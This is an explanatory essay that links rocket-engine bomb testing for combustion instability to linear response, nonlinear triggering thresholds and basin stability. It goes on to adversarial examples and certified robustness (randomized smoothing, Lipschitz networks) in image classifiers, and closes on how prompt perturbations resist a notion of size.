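The first waves differed close to the gun, measuring about 80 and 180 psi, but were equal by the time they reached the opposite wall. Of five sets of repeated pulse-gun shots, four had first waves that agreed to within about 10%, but only three had matching final outcomes.

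Combs and colleagues proposed a mechanism for this. The blast quickly burned the spray already in the chamber. The extra gas raised the average pressure, which slowed the flow of new propellant, so the pressure then fell below normal. The initial oscillation usually weakened at this stage. As the pressure dropped, propellant came in faster than usual and formed a new spray, in which a first tangential oscillation could grow.

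The outcome depended on how fast that oscillation grew before the average pressure settled. If it became strong enough, it drove a third tangential mode, which fits a three-bladed baffle because it has three high-pressure and three low-pressure zones around the wall. The first radial mode appeared with it. With the mixed fuel, almost every lasting instability ended in this combination of modes, whichever device had started it. Their strength seemed to depend on the running conditions, not on the original disturbance.

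The outcome was settled several milliseconds after the blast ended, so small differences in the spray had time to affect it. "Random" here means that nothing the engineers controlled or measured predicted the result, not that it had no cause.

The injector and the fuel did clearly affect recovery. The doublet injector recovered from 19 of 26 bombs, and the triplet from 4 of 18. A gap this wide would occur by chance only about twice in a thousand such comparisons, although the mix of bomb sizes and positions differed between the injectors. With pulse guns, the doublet recovered 39 times out of 50 and the triplet about half the time. With UDMH alone as fuel, the doublet recovered from none of five bombs.

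So engineers could use the test to distinguish between designs, even though they could not predict the result of any one disturbance. They had to repeat the disturbance, because the poor triplet injector would have passed a single-bomb test about one time in five. The size of the first wave would have been a misleading measure of stability, because it was generally larger with the doublet, the injector that recovered more often.

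### The gas that disturbed nothing

None of the 11 gas flows produced a measurable pressure disturbance, even though the nitrogen reached 8 pounds a second, about 23% of the propellant flow. High-speed film showed the gas turning in large eddies between the baffle blades, and a sensor on the injector recorded vibrations above 250 times the acceleration of gravity. In most engine tests, vibration that strong could have made an automatic monitor shut the engine down for an instability that did not exist.

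The engineers concluded that combustion with these propellants responded to sudden pressure but not to sideways movement of the gas. In earlier work with kerosene and liquid oxygen, by contrast, gas flows had started instabilities, and the ratings had repeated to within 5 or 10%.

The F-1's pulser triggered no instability because it was too weak where the propellants burned. The gas flows were strong, but they were the wrong kind of disturbance. An engineer who used only the pulser would have seen no instability in 11 attempts, even though a gram of explosive could make the same chamber oscillate violently. Likewise, when someone adds noise to a neural network and nothing happens, the noise may have been too weak or of the wrong kind.

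### How much control the tester really had

The argument for artificial disturbances was that testers could control their timing, size and mode, but the firings only partly supported each claim. Timing was reliable with the pulse guns, whose cartridges sat behind the diaphragm and never went off from heat. Bombs were harder to time. Three failed to fire on schedule, probably because hot gas had melted the insulation on their wires, and two others lost their cases and went off from the heat. Each firing could use only one bomb, because a few cycles of oscillation would probably break or dislodge any others.

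Testers could control the size of only the first wave, and only within the limits of the equations. They had even less control over the mode, because the oscillation in the chamber usually changed from its initial mode to another within a few milliseconds.

Combs and colleagues found no single device that would suit every engine. To show with reasonable assurance that nothing could start an instability, they recommended combining pulse guns firing along the wall with bombs at the centre and near the nozzle. They also suggested building a device that could send repeated pulses. A series of pulses could show when the engine is most vulnerable, whereas a single explosion measures its sensitivity at only one instant.

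They made much less progress on whether an explosion resembles anything that happens naturally. They did not compare their bombs with a natural trigger of similar strength. The closest they came was filming two brief flashes in the corner between the injector, the baffle and the wall. The engineers first took these for "pops", isolated jumps in pressure that sometimes occur with these propellants, but the pressure sensors recorded only very slight disturbances. Combs and colleagues thought that bombs and pulse guns were probably closer to natural triggers than gas flows were, but they had no measurements of natural triggers to support this judgement.

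### Letting the engine supply the disturbance

Changing the operating conditions until an engine becomes unstable avoids that objection. An engineer can map the boundary of the unstable region before and after a design change to see how far the boundary has moved. Combs and colleagues thought such ratings could be quite repeatable.

But this method does not show how large the natural disturbances were when the instability began. Most of this work used small research motors that were cheap to fire often. Most of the large engines tested with this method burned hydrogen.

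One method measures an engine's safety margin against ordinary roughness as conditions change, and the other measures its margin against a large shock under present conditions. An engine could have a wide margin of one kind and a narrow margin of the other, so agreement between the methods is more informative than a second result from either alone.

Rocketdyne later used both bomb tests and temperature changes in a study of liquid oxygen with methane, described in *LOX/Hydrocarbon Combustion Instability Investigation* (Jensen, Dodson and Claflin, 1989). Rocketdyne wanted to find out whether fuels such as methane behaved like hydrogen, the fuel for which engineers had most often used the temperature method.

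### From company practice to written standard

When the 1966 study appeared, development contracts already asked for proof of dynamic stability and often named one of the three devices as the source of the disturbance. The practice entered the reference literature in 1972, when Harrje and Reardon's *Liquid Propellant Rocket Combustion Instability* (NASA SP-194) covered stability rating alongside theory and design. NASA's *Liquid Rocket Engine Combustion Stabilization Devices* (1974) added design criteria for baffles and for acoustic absorbers, which take energy out of the pressure waves.

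The criterion for passing came from Publication 247 (1973) of the Chemical Propulsion Information Agency, a US clearing house for rocket research. The publication set out guidelines for specifying and verifying stability, and the damp-time limit that NASA later applied to Fastrac originated in it. Because of the square root in the limit's formula, a faster oscillation is allowed less time but more cycles to die away. At 2,188 hertz, the calculated first tangential frequency of the 1966 chamber, the limit is 27 milliseconds, or 58 cycles, compared with 28 cycles at the F-1's 500 hertz.

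Combs and colleagues had counted an engine as dynamically stable if it recovered within 100 milliseconds. Several of their recoveries took more than 30 milliseconds and would have failed under the later limit of 27 milliseconds. A common limit makes results comparable, but it does not mark the exact point at which the engine becomes dangerous.

The tests soon became part of the development of the Space Shuttle's manoeuvring engine. *Space shuttle maneuvering engine reusable thrust chamber program. Task 11* reports bomb tests of one injector over the engine's range of chamber pressures and mixtures, with the fuel heated to the temperature it would have after cooling the chamber. One possible reason for this care is that the injector's only previous bomb tests had left out a film of coolant meant to flow past the damping cavities, as Pauckert reports in *Low G Stability Test Report Data Dump*.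 As with the triplet injector in 1966, results from one arrangement could not be assumed to hold for another.

In a 1997 Usenet post archived as *combustion instability*, the spaceflight writer Henry Spencer wrote that bombing had become the standard technique for testing dynamic stability, partly because of the F-1. He added that engines that inject one propellant as a fast gas and the other as a liquid, such as the Space Shuttle's main engine, seemed almost immune to high-frequency instability.

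Engineers have also tried to reduce testing. In 1988, experts from US industry, universities and government formed a panel under JANNAF, a body through which NASA and the armed services coordinate rocket research. According to *JANNAF liquid rocket combustion instability panel research recommendations*, the panel's long-term goal was a set of models accurate enough to predict stability for any chamber shape or operating condition, with as few small-scale tests as possible. Test rules were still under discussion when JANNAF (2011) circulated a draft guideline on tests for liquid rocket engines, which it described as a starting point and not an approved position. The draft went to an export-controlled meeting, and such restrictions may help explain why there are few public records of recent bomb tests.

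Some recent studies examine instabilities that arise without a deliberate disturbance. *Experimental Investigation of Self-Excited Combustion Instabilities in a LOX/LNG Rocket Combustor* (Martin, Armbruster and colleagues, 2021) describes two such instabilities in a research chamber at DLR, the German Aerospace Center. The chamber burned liquid oxygen and liquefied natural gas under conditions similar to those in an upper-stage engine. The researchers explained one of the instabilities, a tangential mode, by an interaction between the chamber and the oxygen injectors, and they had seen a similar mechanism with hydrogen. Such an interaction is strongest when the chamber and the injectors have matching natural frequencies, so a bomb test at a single operating condition could miss it if the frequencies were far apart there.

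## What a pulse reveals about a system: linear response and hidden thresholds

The Rocketdyne engineers of 1966 could not convert ratings between devices. In a linear system, the conversion would have been routine arithmetic. A system is linear if its response to two disturbances together is the sum of its responses to each alone, so doubling a disturbance doubles the response. If the system also behaves the same way over time, engineers can work out its response to any disturbance from its response to a single sharp tap. A rocket chamber is close to linear only while the disturbances are small.

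### Predicting every response from one

An impulse is a push so short that it ends before the system has had time to react. The impulse response, h, is the output that follows a push of unit strength. Suppose a system, measured once a second, responds to such a push with outputs of 1, 0.5 and 0.25, then 0. An engineer plans to push it with strength 2 and, a second later, with strength 3. The first push contributes 2, 1 and 0.5. The second contributes 3, 1.5 and 0.75, starting a second later. By adding these contributions, the engineer can predict outputs of 2, 4, 2 and 0.75 without running the experiment.

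Engineers can treat any input as a series of short pushes. As the pushes become infinitely short, the sum becomes an integral called a convolution:

y(t) = ∫₀^∞ h(τ) u(t − τ) dτ

Here u is the input and y is the output. The push a time τ ago had strength u(t − τ), and h(τ) is the effect a unit push still has a time τ later.

The same information can take the form of a frequency response:

H(ω) = ∫₀^∞ h(t) e^(−iωt) dt

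If the input is a steady sine wave of angular frequency ω (2π times the number of cycles per second), the output settles into a sine wave of the same frequency. The size of H(ω) is the factor by which the wave's height changes, and its phase is the shift in timing. Juniper and Sujith describe how combustion engineers apply this to flames with a "flame transfer function", which relates changes in heat release to changes in gas velocity. Engineers can calculate this function from the flame's impulse response. Its phase shows how long the flame takes to respond, and this delay can determine whether an oscillation grows.

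Damping can be read from the trace after a pulse. A single mode rings as Ce^(−αt) cos(ωt + φ), where C is the initial height, φ is the starting phase and α is the decay rate. Successive peaks shrink by a constant factor, so α is the natural logarithm of the ratio of one peak to the next, divided by the time between them. If a 500-hertz wave falls to a tenth of its height in 45 milliseconds, the final limit for the F-1, α is about 51 per second and each peak is about 10% lower than the last. The constant ratio is also a check on linearity. If the peaks shrink by 3% a cycle while the wave is large and by 10% once it is small, the damping depends on the size of the wave, and the convolution formula no longer applies.

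### What the pulse has to reach

Besides being linear, the system must behave the same way throughout the test, which an engine does not do while it is starting up or changing power. *Experiments and modelling of rate-dependent transition delay in a stochastic subcritical bifurcation* (2018) describes experiments on a laboratory burner in which the fuel-to-air ratio changed steadily. The oscillation, at 150 hertz and over 150 decibels, started later than it would have under fixed conditions. A burner can therefore be quiet during a rapid change even at a setting where it would oscillate if held there.

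The pulse must also excite every mode that matters, and the sensors must detect each of those modes. A very short pulse contains a wide range of frequencies, but a longer one can miss some of them. For example, a steady push that lasts exactly 2 milliseconds barely moves a 500-hertz mode, because the second half of the push cancels the effect of the first. A sensor at the centre of a round chamber would miss the first tangential mode, which has no pressure swing there.

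Control theorists have an exact condition for whether an input varies enough, called persistence of excitation. An input is persistently exciting of order k if no single linear rule connects the values in every stretch of k consecutive values. The input 0, 1, 0 has order 2 because no such rule holds for both of its stretches, (0, 1) and (1, 0). The input 1, 0, 0 does not, because the last value is zero in both (1, 0) and (0, 0). Engineers therefore benefit from recording a quiet period before a pulse as well as after it, since otherwise they may be unable to separate the effect of the pulse from motion that was already there. A steady tone has only order 2 however long it lasts, because any two successive values determine the next.

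Suppose that n numbers describe a system's internal state, and that an engineer wants to know every L-step sequence of inputs and outputs it could produce. Willems and colleagues proved that an input of order n + L guarantees enough data if the system is linear and controllable, meaning that some input can move it to any state. A system with two modes has four state variables, a position and a speed for each mode. For 10-step sequences, the guarantee therefore requires an input of order 14, which takes at least 27 values. Every other L-step sequence is then a weighted sum of L-step pieces of the recorded one. *Formulas for Data-driven Control* (2019) uses this result to design controllers without first building a model.

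Shakouri, van Waarde and Camlibel (2025), in *A New Perspective on Willems' Fundamental Lemma*, proved the converse. For any input that falls short of the required order, they can construct a controllable system and a starting state for which the data are not enough. A weaker input may still be enough for a particular system, and in their example with two state variables, 1, 0, 0 works from every starting state. But an engineer who does not yet know the system cannot rely on a weaker input being enough.

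These guarantees apply to linear systems and, in their basic form, to measurements without noise. They require the input to vary over time, but not to be large. An engine's linear behaviour can therefore be identified perfectly from a signal that never exceeds 1% of the chamber pressure, but that test would reveal nothing about how the engine would respond to a wave fifty times as large.

### A threshold that a small pulse misses

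A simple oscillator shows how a careful small-pulse test can lead to the wrong conclusion. Let A be the amplitude of its oscillation, and let it change at the rate

dA/dt = A(−0.25 + 1.25A² − A⁴)

The −0.25 term represents damping, the 1.25A² term represents extra driving that appears as the oscillation grows, and the −A⁴ term eventually stops the growth. The bracket is negative when A is below 0.5, positive between 0.5 and 1, and negative above 1, so any oscillation that starts below 0.5 dies away, and any that starts above 0.5 settles at an amplitude of 1.

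An engineer who gives this system a pulse of 0.1 sees the amplitude decay at a rate of 0.238, close to the 0.25 of a linear system, and correctly concludes that small disturbances die away. But a disturbance of 0.6 grows, reaching 0.95 after about 4 units of time, whereas the fitted linear model predicts that it will fall to 0.05 in about 10.

The table compares the linear prediction, using a decay rate of 0.25, with the exact solution.

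| Starting amplitude | Predicted time to fall to 0.05 | Actual time to fall to 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 0.3 | 7.2 | 8.3 |
| 0.4 | 8.3 | 10.9 |
| 0.49 | 9.1 | 17.5 |
| 0.51 | 9.3 | never (grows to 0.95 in 10.0) |

Recovery becomes much slower near the threshold, so pulses of increasing size can give a warning. At amplitudes of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the decay rates are 0.238, 0.202 and 0.146. If the engineer plots these rates against A² and draws a straight line through the first and last points, the line reaches zero at an amplitude of about 0.47. This is a good estimate of the true threshold, even though no pulse came near it. But the measurements would have to be precise, because at 0.1 the decay rate is only 5% below the linear value, a difference that would disappear in the scatter of any rocket test.

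Some thresholds give no such warning. *How basin stability complements the linear-stability paradigm* (Menck, Heitzig and colleagues, 2013) uses a simplified model of the Amazon rainforest. Trees draw up water that later falls as rain, so the forest can regrow only while its cover C exceeds a critical level. Above that level, cover changes at the rate r(1 − C)C − xC, where r is the growth rate and x is the death rate. With r = 1 and x = 0.2, the forest settles at 80% cover and recovers from small losses at a rate of 0.8. If a drier climate raises the critical level from 30% to 70%, both numbers stay the same, but the forest can survive the loss of only 10 percentage points of cover instead of 50.

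### Triggering in flames

The oscillator's threshold depends on how strong the damping is. Suppose an engineer can replace −0.25 with an adjustable number μ, perhaps by changing the flow or the mixture. Every disturbance dies away when μ is below about −0.39, and even the smallest one grows when μ is above zero. In between, a disturbance grows only if it exceeds the threshold, which falls from about 0.65 at μ = −0.35 to 0.2 at μ = −0.05. When μ passes zero, the system jumps from silence to a large oscillation, which then persists until μ is brought back down to about −0.39.

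This pattern is called a subcritical bifurcation. A bifurcation is a change in the number or stability of the states a system can settle into. In a supercritical bifurcation, the oscillation instead starts at zero size and grows gradually. A system can also combine the two. *Mean-field synchronization model of turbulent thermoacoustic transitions* (2022) discusses combustors that first develop a modest oscillation and then jump to a much larger one.

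Early rocket theory concentrated on small disturbances. In *Theory of Combustion Instability in Liquid Propellant Rocket Motors* (1956), Crocco and Cheng called combustion unstable if any small disturbance tended to grow until nonlinear effects limited it, and stable if disturbances tended to die away, however rough the combustion was. In 1969 Crocco wrote that engineers could now make rockets linearly stable without too much difficulty, a claim Juniper and Sujith call misplaced optimism. He also asked whether disturbances above a certain size might still grow, a question other researchers had already studied in many experiments and calculations.

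*Driving Mechanisms for Combustion Instability* (Sirignano, 2015) describes a computer model of a rocket chamber with a mean pressure of 200 atmospheres. Disturbances of less than 20 atmospheres died away, while larger ones grew into a lasting oscillation of about 154 atmospheres. Disturbances near the threshold changed slowly, as in the oscillator, but calculations of up to 120 cycles showed the same outcomes. The threshold was a tenth of the mean pressure, far below the first jump from an F-1 bomb, though the model was not of the F-1.

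Juniper derived an equation for the simplest case, a tube containing a heat source whose output depends on the speed of the gas:

dr/dt = ½(λq₁ − ζ)r + ⅜λ(1 + λ²ω²)q₃r³

Here r is the amplitude of the sound wave, ω is its angular frequency, ζ is the damping and λ is the delay before the heat source reacts. q₁ and q₃ measure how strongly the heat release depends on the gas speed and on its cube. Small waves die away if λq₁ is less than ζ. If q₃ is positive, larger waves receive extra driving, and above some amplitude the total driving exceeds the damping. The worked oscillator also has a linear term, −0.25A, and a cubic term, 1.25A³, plus a −A⁵ term that limits the growth.

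Engineers can use the equation to assess the risk of triggering without setting off an instability. They can estimate q₁ and q₃ from measurements at modest amplitudes, and a positive q₃ means that triggering is possible. A negative q₃ does not rule it out, because higher-order terms can still create a threshold at larger amplitudes.

Researchers disagree about where the nonlinearity comes from. Juniper reports that earlier studies could not explain triggering by the nonlinear motion of the gas alone, and therefore concentrates on the flame. Sirignano, who worked on the 1960s calculations at Princeton, replies that those calculations did predict triggering with a linear model of combustion. The disagreement matters to anyone building a model, but it does not affect a bomb test, which is one advantage of testing the engine directly.

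Experimenters have located the threshold in simpler equipment, such as a Rijke tube, an open pipe with a heated wire inside that can make the air hum. In experiments that Juniper reviews, researchers set a Rijke tube and a flame in a duct to conditions where both silence and humming were possible. They briefly drove the quiet system at its humming frequency. When they stopped, the sound either faded or kept growing by itself, very slowly if its amplitude was just above the threshold. *Non-normality of thermoacoustic interactions* (2011) first mapped the subcritical bifurcation of a Rijke tube, then determined the amplitudes at which the tube behaved linearly for each heater power, and only then measured its linear properties. This order makes sense for any system that might have a threshold.

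### Disturbances of the same size

Disturbances in the worked oscillator differ only in size, but a real chamber has many modes, and how a disturbance divides its energy among them also matters. Juniper describes a calculation with two modes in which the triggering threshold varied considerably with their relative phase. Triggering occurred only if the first mode started out larger than the second.

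One reason for this is transient growth, in which a disturbance grows for a while even though every mode of the system is damped. Consider two quantities that follow the equations

dx/dt = −x + 10y and dy/dt = −2y

If the system starts with x = 1 and y = 0, x decays. If it starts with an equal disturbance in y instead (x = 0 and y = 1), y feeds x, which rises to 2.5 before both decay. Suppose the full system also has a nonlinear effect that takes over once x exceeds 2. The disturbance in y will trigger it, but the equal disturbance in x will not. Systems with this property are called non-normal.

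Juniper (2010), in *Triggering in the horizontal Rijke tube*, searched a computer model for the lowest-energy disturbance that could start a lasting oscillation. The threshold in this model includes an unstable oscillation, which in principle repeats for ever, but the slightest change makes it die away or grow into a large hum. The lowest-energy disturbance had slightly less energy than the minimum the unstable oscillation reaches during its cycle. It grew rapidly at first, stayed near the unstable oscillation for many cycles and then rose to full size. Triggering was possible over about half the range of heater settings in which small disturbances died away.

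Juniper's 2010 paper also warned that very little energy might trigger real systems, because transient growth in them was thought to be 100,000 to a million times stronger than in the model. That warning relied on a mistake in someone else's work. As Juniper later recounted, Luca Magri found the error, and a correction in 2013 lowered the estimate of the largest energy growth from 10⁵–10⁷ to about 1–10. The shape of a disturbance still matters, but much less than the early figures suggested.

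The most dangerous disturbances had most of their energy at low frequencies, so Waugh, Geuss and Juniper compared different kinds of noise in a model. Noise concentrated at low frequencies triggered oscillations more effectively than noise spread evenly across frequencies or concentrated at high ones. In further simulations, strong noise made the sudden jump of a subcritical bifurcation look like a gradual rise, so an engineer who saw a noisy combustor grow steadily louder could easily conclude that it had no threshold.

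### Building a model or running a trial

An engineer can disturb a system to identify a model of it or to test whether it survives. Identifying a model requires small, precisely known disturbances that excite many modes and leave the system unchanged. For a survival test, the disturbance should be at least as severe as anything expected in service, and the engineer only needs to measure whether and how quickly the system recovers.

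The bomb test was mainly a trial. An exploding charge is a poor tool for system identification because it burns much of the spray in the chamber, which changes the system being measured. The engineers also knew the size of the first wave only roughly. They recorded frequencies and damp times but used them to compare designs and check a limit, not to predict the response to other disturbances.

One failure in a trial proves that a dangerous response exists under those conditions, but a recovery proves only that the engine can survive that disturbance. A linear model from small pulses applies to small disturbances of any shape and can show whether damping weakens as conditions change, but it cannot rule out a threshold for larger ones.

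Some researchers measure a flame's response at several amplitudes as well as several frequencies. They can then calculate which oscillations the flame could sustain and which of those are unstable. Juniper describes how Noiray and colleagues used this method to predict when a burner with many small flames would switch from one state of oscillation to another, and their experiments agreed. The measurements can be reused for a different duct if the duct does not change the flame. But the method assumes that the sound is a pure tone, and real combustion is often less regular.

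### Counting recoveries

If engineers cannot calculate the threshold, they can sample disturbances and count how often the system recovers. Menck and colleagues call the resulting probability basin stability. In the general form given in *Stochastic basins of attraction and generalized committor functions* (2018), it is

S = ∫ 1_B(x) ρ(x) dx

Here x is the state just after the disturbance, and 1_B(x) is 1 if x lies in the basin of attraction of normal operation and 0 otherwise. The tester has to choose the function ρ, which describes how likely each disturbed state is.

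The range of starting amplitudes can greatly change the measured basin stability. If a tester draws amplitudes for the worked oscillator evenly between 0 and 1, its basin stability is 50%. If the tester draws them evenly between 0 and 0.4, it is 100%. Both figures are correct, but they are useful only when reported with the range. Menck and colleagues also tried different ranges in their study comparing networks of linked oscillators, but their main comparison came out the same.

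In practice, testers draw T disturbances at random and count the number M from which the system returns. The estimate of S is M/T, and its standard error is

√(S(1 − S)/T)

With 500 trials the standard error is below 0.023, whatever the true value. *Bounding the first exit from the basin* (2017) points out that this error does not depend on how many dimensions the system has, although each trial takes longer in a larger system. According to *Basins of attraction in forced systems with time-varying dissipation* (2014), an estimate of 5% has a margin of error of 0.43 percentage points after 10,000 trials, and reducing that to 0.04 takes a million trials.

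Rocket engineers had far fewer trials. The triplet injector in the 1966 study recovered from 4 of 18 bombs, or 22%, with a standard error of about 10 percentage points. The figure is also hard to interpret because the engineers chose the bombs' sizes and positions rather than sampling them at random from the disturbances an engine might meet.

The standard error is misleading when the system recovers every time. *Deciphering the imprint of topology on nonlinear dynamical network stability* (2016) simulated 200 disturbances at each point of its networks. When the system recovers from all 200, the formula gives an error of zero, as if failure were impossible, so the study used a corrected estimate.

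If each trial fails independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so after n trials without a failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. The limit is 1.5% after 200 trials, and lowering it to one in a thousand requires 3,000 trials. One F-1 injector damped the disturbances from all twelve bombs in a series, which puts the upper limit on its failure rate at about 25% (the exact calculation gives 22%).

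The limit applies only to disturbances drawn from the same distribution. In the oscillator from the worked example, three thousand pulses of up to 0.4 would all die away, and the tester could correctly put the failure rate for such pulses below 0.1%, but every pulse between 0.5 and 1 would still trigger the oscillator. The trials must also be independent. Ten bombs in one engine on one afternoon share the same injector and weather, so testers learn less about the design from them than from one bomb in each of ten engines.

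Basin stability counts slow and fast recoveries equally, but rocket engineers also set a time limit for recovery. *Constrained basin stability for studying transient phenomena in dynamical systems* extends the measure so that it can account for return time, which lets a tester count only the recoveries that finish within the permitted damp time.

Sampling can estimate how often a system recovers even when individual outcomes are unpredictable. *Potentials and Limits to Basin Stability Estimation* (2016) examined systems in which the boundary between recovery and failure is so finely folded that a rounding error can change the result of a trial. The overall fraction of recoveries was still reliable. It was less reliable when the basins of different states were completely intermingled, because rounding errors then affected the fraction about as much as sampling error did, or more. The 1966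 engine's recovery rates were also informative even though individual outcomes were unpredictable, but no one has shown that its basins had this structure.

Random sampling is a poor way to find a rare but dangerous disturbance. In a system with N dimensions, a random disturbance typically has only 1/√N of its length along any one direction. If a system with 100 dimensions fails when it moves 0.5 in one particular direction, a random disturbance must typically have a length of about 5 to push it that far. Juniper's search for the least energetic trigger avoided this problem by using the model's equations to improve each guess. In a language model, a layer may have 4,096 activations for each token, so random noise would have to be about 64 times as large as a disturbance aimed in the right direction.

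## Disturbing inputs: image noise and reworded prompts

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "cauliflower" or "panda". Its input is d numbers, one for each colour of each pixel, so a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has d = 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528. A tester can change each number by as little as they like, so small pulses are possible and the mathematics is fairly simple. A well-known weakness of these classifiers is that someone who knows the network can usually find a change too faint to see that moves a picture into the wrong class. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. Random noise of the same size almost never changes the class.

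### Random noise and the worst direction

The simplest classifier is linear and has two classes. It computes a score s(x) = w·x + b, where x is the picture, w is a list of d weights and b is a constant, and the sign of the score decides the class. A disturbance r changes the score by

w·r = ‖w‖ ‖r‖ cos θ

Here ‖r‖ is the length of the disturbance (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) and θ is the angle between r and w. A disturbance of a given length has the most effect when it points in the same direction as w or the opposite direction, where cos θ is 1 or −1. The shortest disturbance that reverses the decision therefore has length |s(x)|/‖w‖.

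A random disturbance typically has 1/√d of its length along w. The squared cosines of its angles with any d perpendicular axes add up to 1, so each is 1/d on average, including the one for an axis along w. A random disturbance must therefore be about √d times as long as the worst one to move the score equally, or about 388 times for the 224-by-224 picture. This factor varies widely between directions. If the tester may push either way along each direction, the factor is below 200 for about one random direction in twenty and above 6,000 for another one in twenty.

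Real classifiers have curved boundaries between their classes. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved in *Robustness of classifiers* that roughly the same rule holds if the boundary is flat enough. They also covered cases between chance and full choice, in which the tester draws m directions at random and then looks for the most damaging combination of them. The factor is then about √(d/m). If m is 1% of d, the factor falls from 388 to 10.

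The theorem requires a minimum radius for the largest ball that fits against the boundary on either side. For m = d/100, the radius must be at least about 500 times the distance from the picture to the boundary. For a single random direction and a 224-by-224 picture, it must be more than 750,000 times that distance. Fawzi and colleagues tested four networks on 1,000 pictures each, and the average lengths they measured were within 10% of the prediction. The smallest m they tested was d/100, so their results are good evidence for the factor of 10 but weaker evidence for the factor of 388.

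A rocket chamber is much easier to disturb in a dangerous way, because it has only a few modes that the burning can drive strongly, and one bomb can excite several at once. Different devices often led to the same lasting instability, as in the 1966 chamber, so engineers did not have to aim precisely. In a classifier, the dangerous direction is one among 150,528 and can differ from picture to picture. A classifier that withstands random noise may still fail under a chosen disturbance hundreds of times smaller.

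Random noise can nevertheless reveal roughly how close the danger is, provided the tester counts errors. Suppose that noise with standard deviation σ in each number causes errors in a fraction μ of the noisy copies of a picture. For a linear classifier, the nearest error is then at a distance of

−σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, work through a case with small pictures of 3,072 numbers. Noise with σ = 0.1 has a length of about 5.5, and an error rate of 1% implies an error at a distance of only 0.23. They then measured real networks and found that most pictures lay close to this linear prediction.

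One of their examples also shows how the estimate can mislead. A network classified 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda image as a miniature poodle, which implied a poodle error at a distance of 0.246. A deliberate search for a poodle error found one at 0.189, but a search that accepted any wrong class found an error at 0.024. An estimate based only on the poodle errors would therefore have overstated the safety margin by a factor of about ten. The method also works only if some of the noisy copies produce errors. If the nearest error lies at a distance of 0.5 and σ is 0.1, the linear formula predicts about one error in 3.5 million noisy copies.

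### When noise gives a guarantee

Noise can do more if it becomes part of the classifier. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any classifier f and build a new one, g. To classify a picture, g adds random noise to many copies of it, runs f on each copy and returns the most common class. If the top class has probability p_A under the noise and the runner-up has probability p_B, no disturbance shorter than

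R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can change the answer of g. In practice the tester assumes the worst case, p_B = 1 − p_A, and the formula becomes R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, R is 0.5 × 2.326, or about 1.16. On a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, a disturbance of length 1 could change a thousand of the numbers by 8 steps out of 255. The noise itself has a length of about 0.5 × 388 = 194, so it is some 167 times as long as the disturbances it protects against.

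The proof asks which classifier f would suffer most when the picture moves by a disturbance δ. The answer is a linear one with its boundary at right angles to δ. For that classifier, the probability of the top class falls from p_A to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ)

In the example, at least 91% of the noisy copies keep their class when the image moves by 0.5, and at least half do when it moves by 1.16. Every other classifier with the same p_A keeps at least these shares, so the guarantee holds without assumptions about the network. Cohen and colleagues also proved that the two probabilities alone cannot guarantee a larger radius.

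The guarantee covers g but not the original network f. The noisy copies nearly all lie about 194 away from the picture, so f's answer to the picture itself has practically no influence on the vote, and f may still fail on the clean picture or on an almost identical one. Smoothing is therefore more like fitting a baffle in an engine than setting off a bomb in it, because it changes the system instead of testing it.

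A tester has to estimate p_A by counting, so the number of samples limits the radius, much as the number of firings limits how reliable an engine can be shown to be. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per picture and accepted a 0.1% risk of a false certificate. Even if all 100,000 copies land in the same class, the true probability could be as low as 99.993%, which caps the radius at 3.8σ. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, their method correctly classified and certified 49% of the pictures at a radius of 0.5, 37% at 1, 19% at 2 and 12% at 3. Stronger noise allows larger radii but hides detail. The classifier that did best at radius 0.5 was right on 67% of undisturbed pictures, while the one that did best at radius 3 was right on only 44%.

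Certification is also slow. According to *RRISE* (2026), certifying 50,000 ImageNet pictures this way takes more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor. The paper examines whether a trained estimator could replace most of the repeated passes.

Much recent work improves the classifier inside the vote. A common set-up puts a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise, in front of an ordinary classifier. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) does this with a classifier that correctly labels 88.6% of clean ImageNet pictures. The denoiser can misestimate the amount of noise and pass on pictures unlike those the classifier was trained on. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) trains the classifier to handle such pictures, and reports the best certified accuracy at the time on ImageNet and two collections of smaller pictures. *Dual Randomized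 Smoothing* (2025) drops the requirement that every picture receive the same level of noise.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports a much larger improvement, measuring disturbances by the sum of the changes instead of their length. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures, it gives a certified accuracy of 81.0% at radius 3, against 29.2% for the best earlier method in the comparison. But it calculates the effect of noise through a linear approximation of the network. Such an approximation can miss the thresholds that a certificate is meant to rule out, as it did for the oscillator in the previous section.

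Another approach limits a network's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the network can magnify a change in its input. If the top score leads the next by M, and the difference between the two scores has a Lipschitz constant of L, no disturbance shorter than M/L can change the class. This guarantee applies to the network itself and requires only one pass through it. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) explains that most standard networks have a Lipschitz constant but that training leaves its value unknown, so designers have to build networks whose constant they know. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) ranks these networks and randomized smoothing as the two best current methods for disturbances measured by length.

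Lipschitz networks used to do badly on large collections such as ImageNet. *LipNeXt* (2026) scales them up to a billion weights and certifies ImageNet pictures at radii of 0.14 and 1, with a separately trained network for each radius. *Lipschitz Thinking* makes an exception for attention layers, the parts of a language model that let one token draw on others, so the method does not carry over directly to the models most people use.

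### Text has no small pulse

A tester cannot move one word 1% of the way towards another. The smallest change to a prompt (the text given to a language model) is a single character, which may make no difference or may turn "now" into "not". Testers therefore measure size in other ways, such as the share of words they change, but two changes of the same size can have very different effects. A paraphrase may replace nearly every token without changing the meaning.

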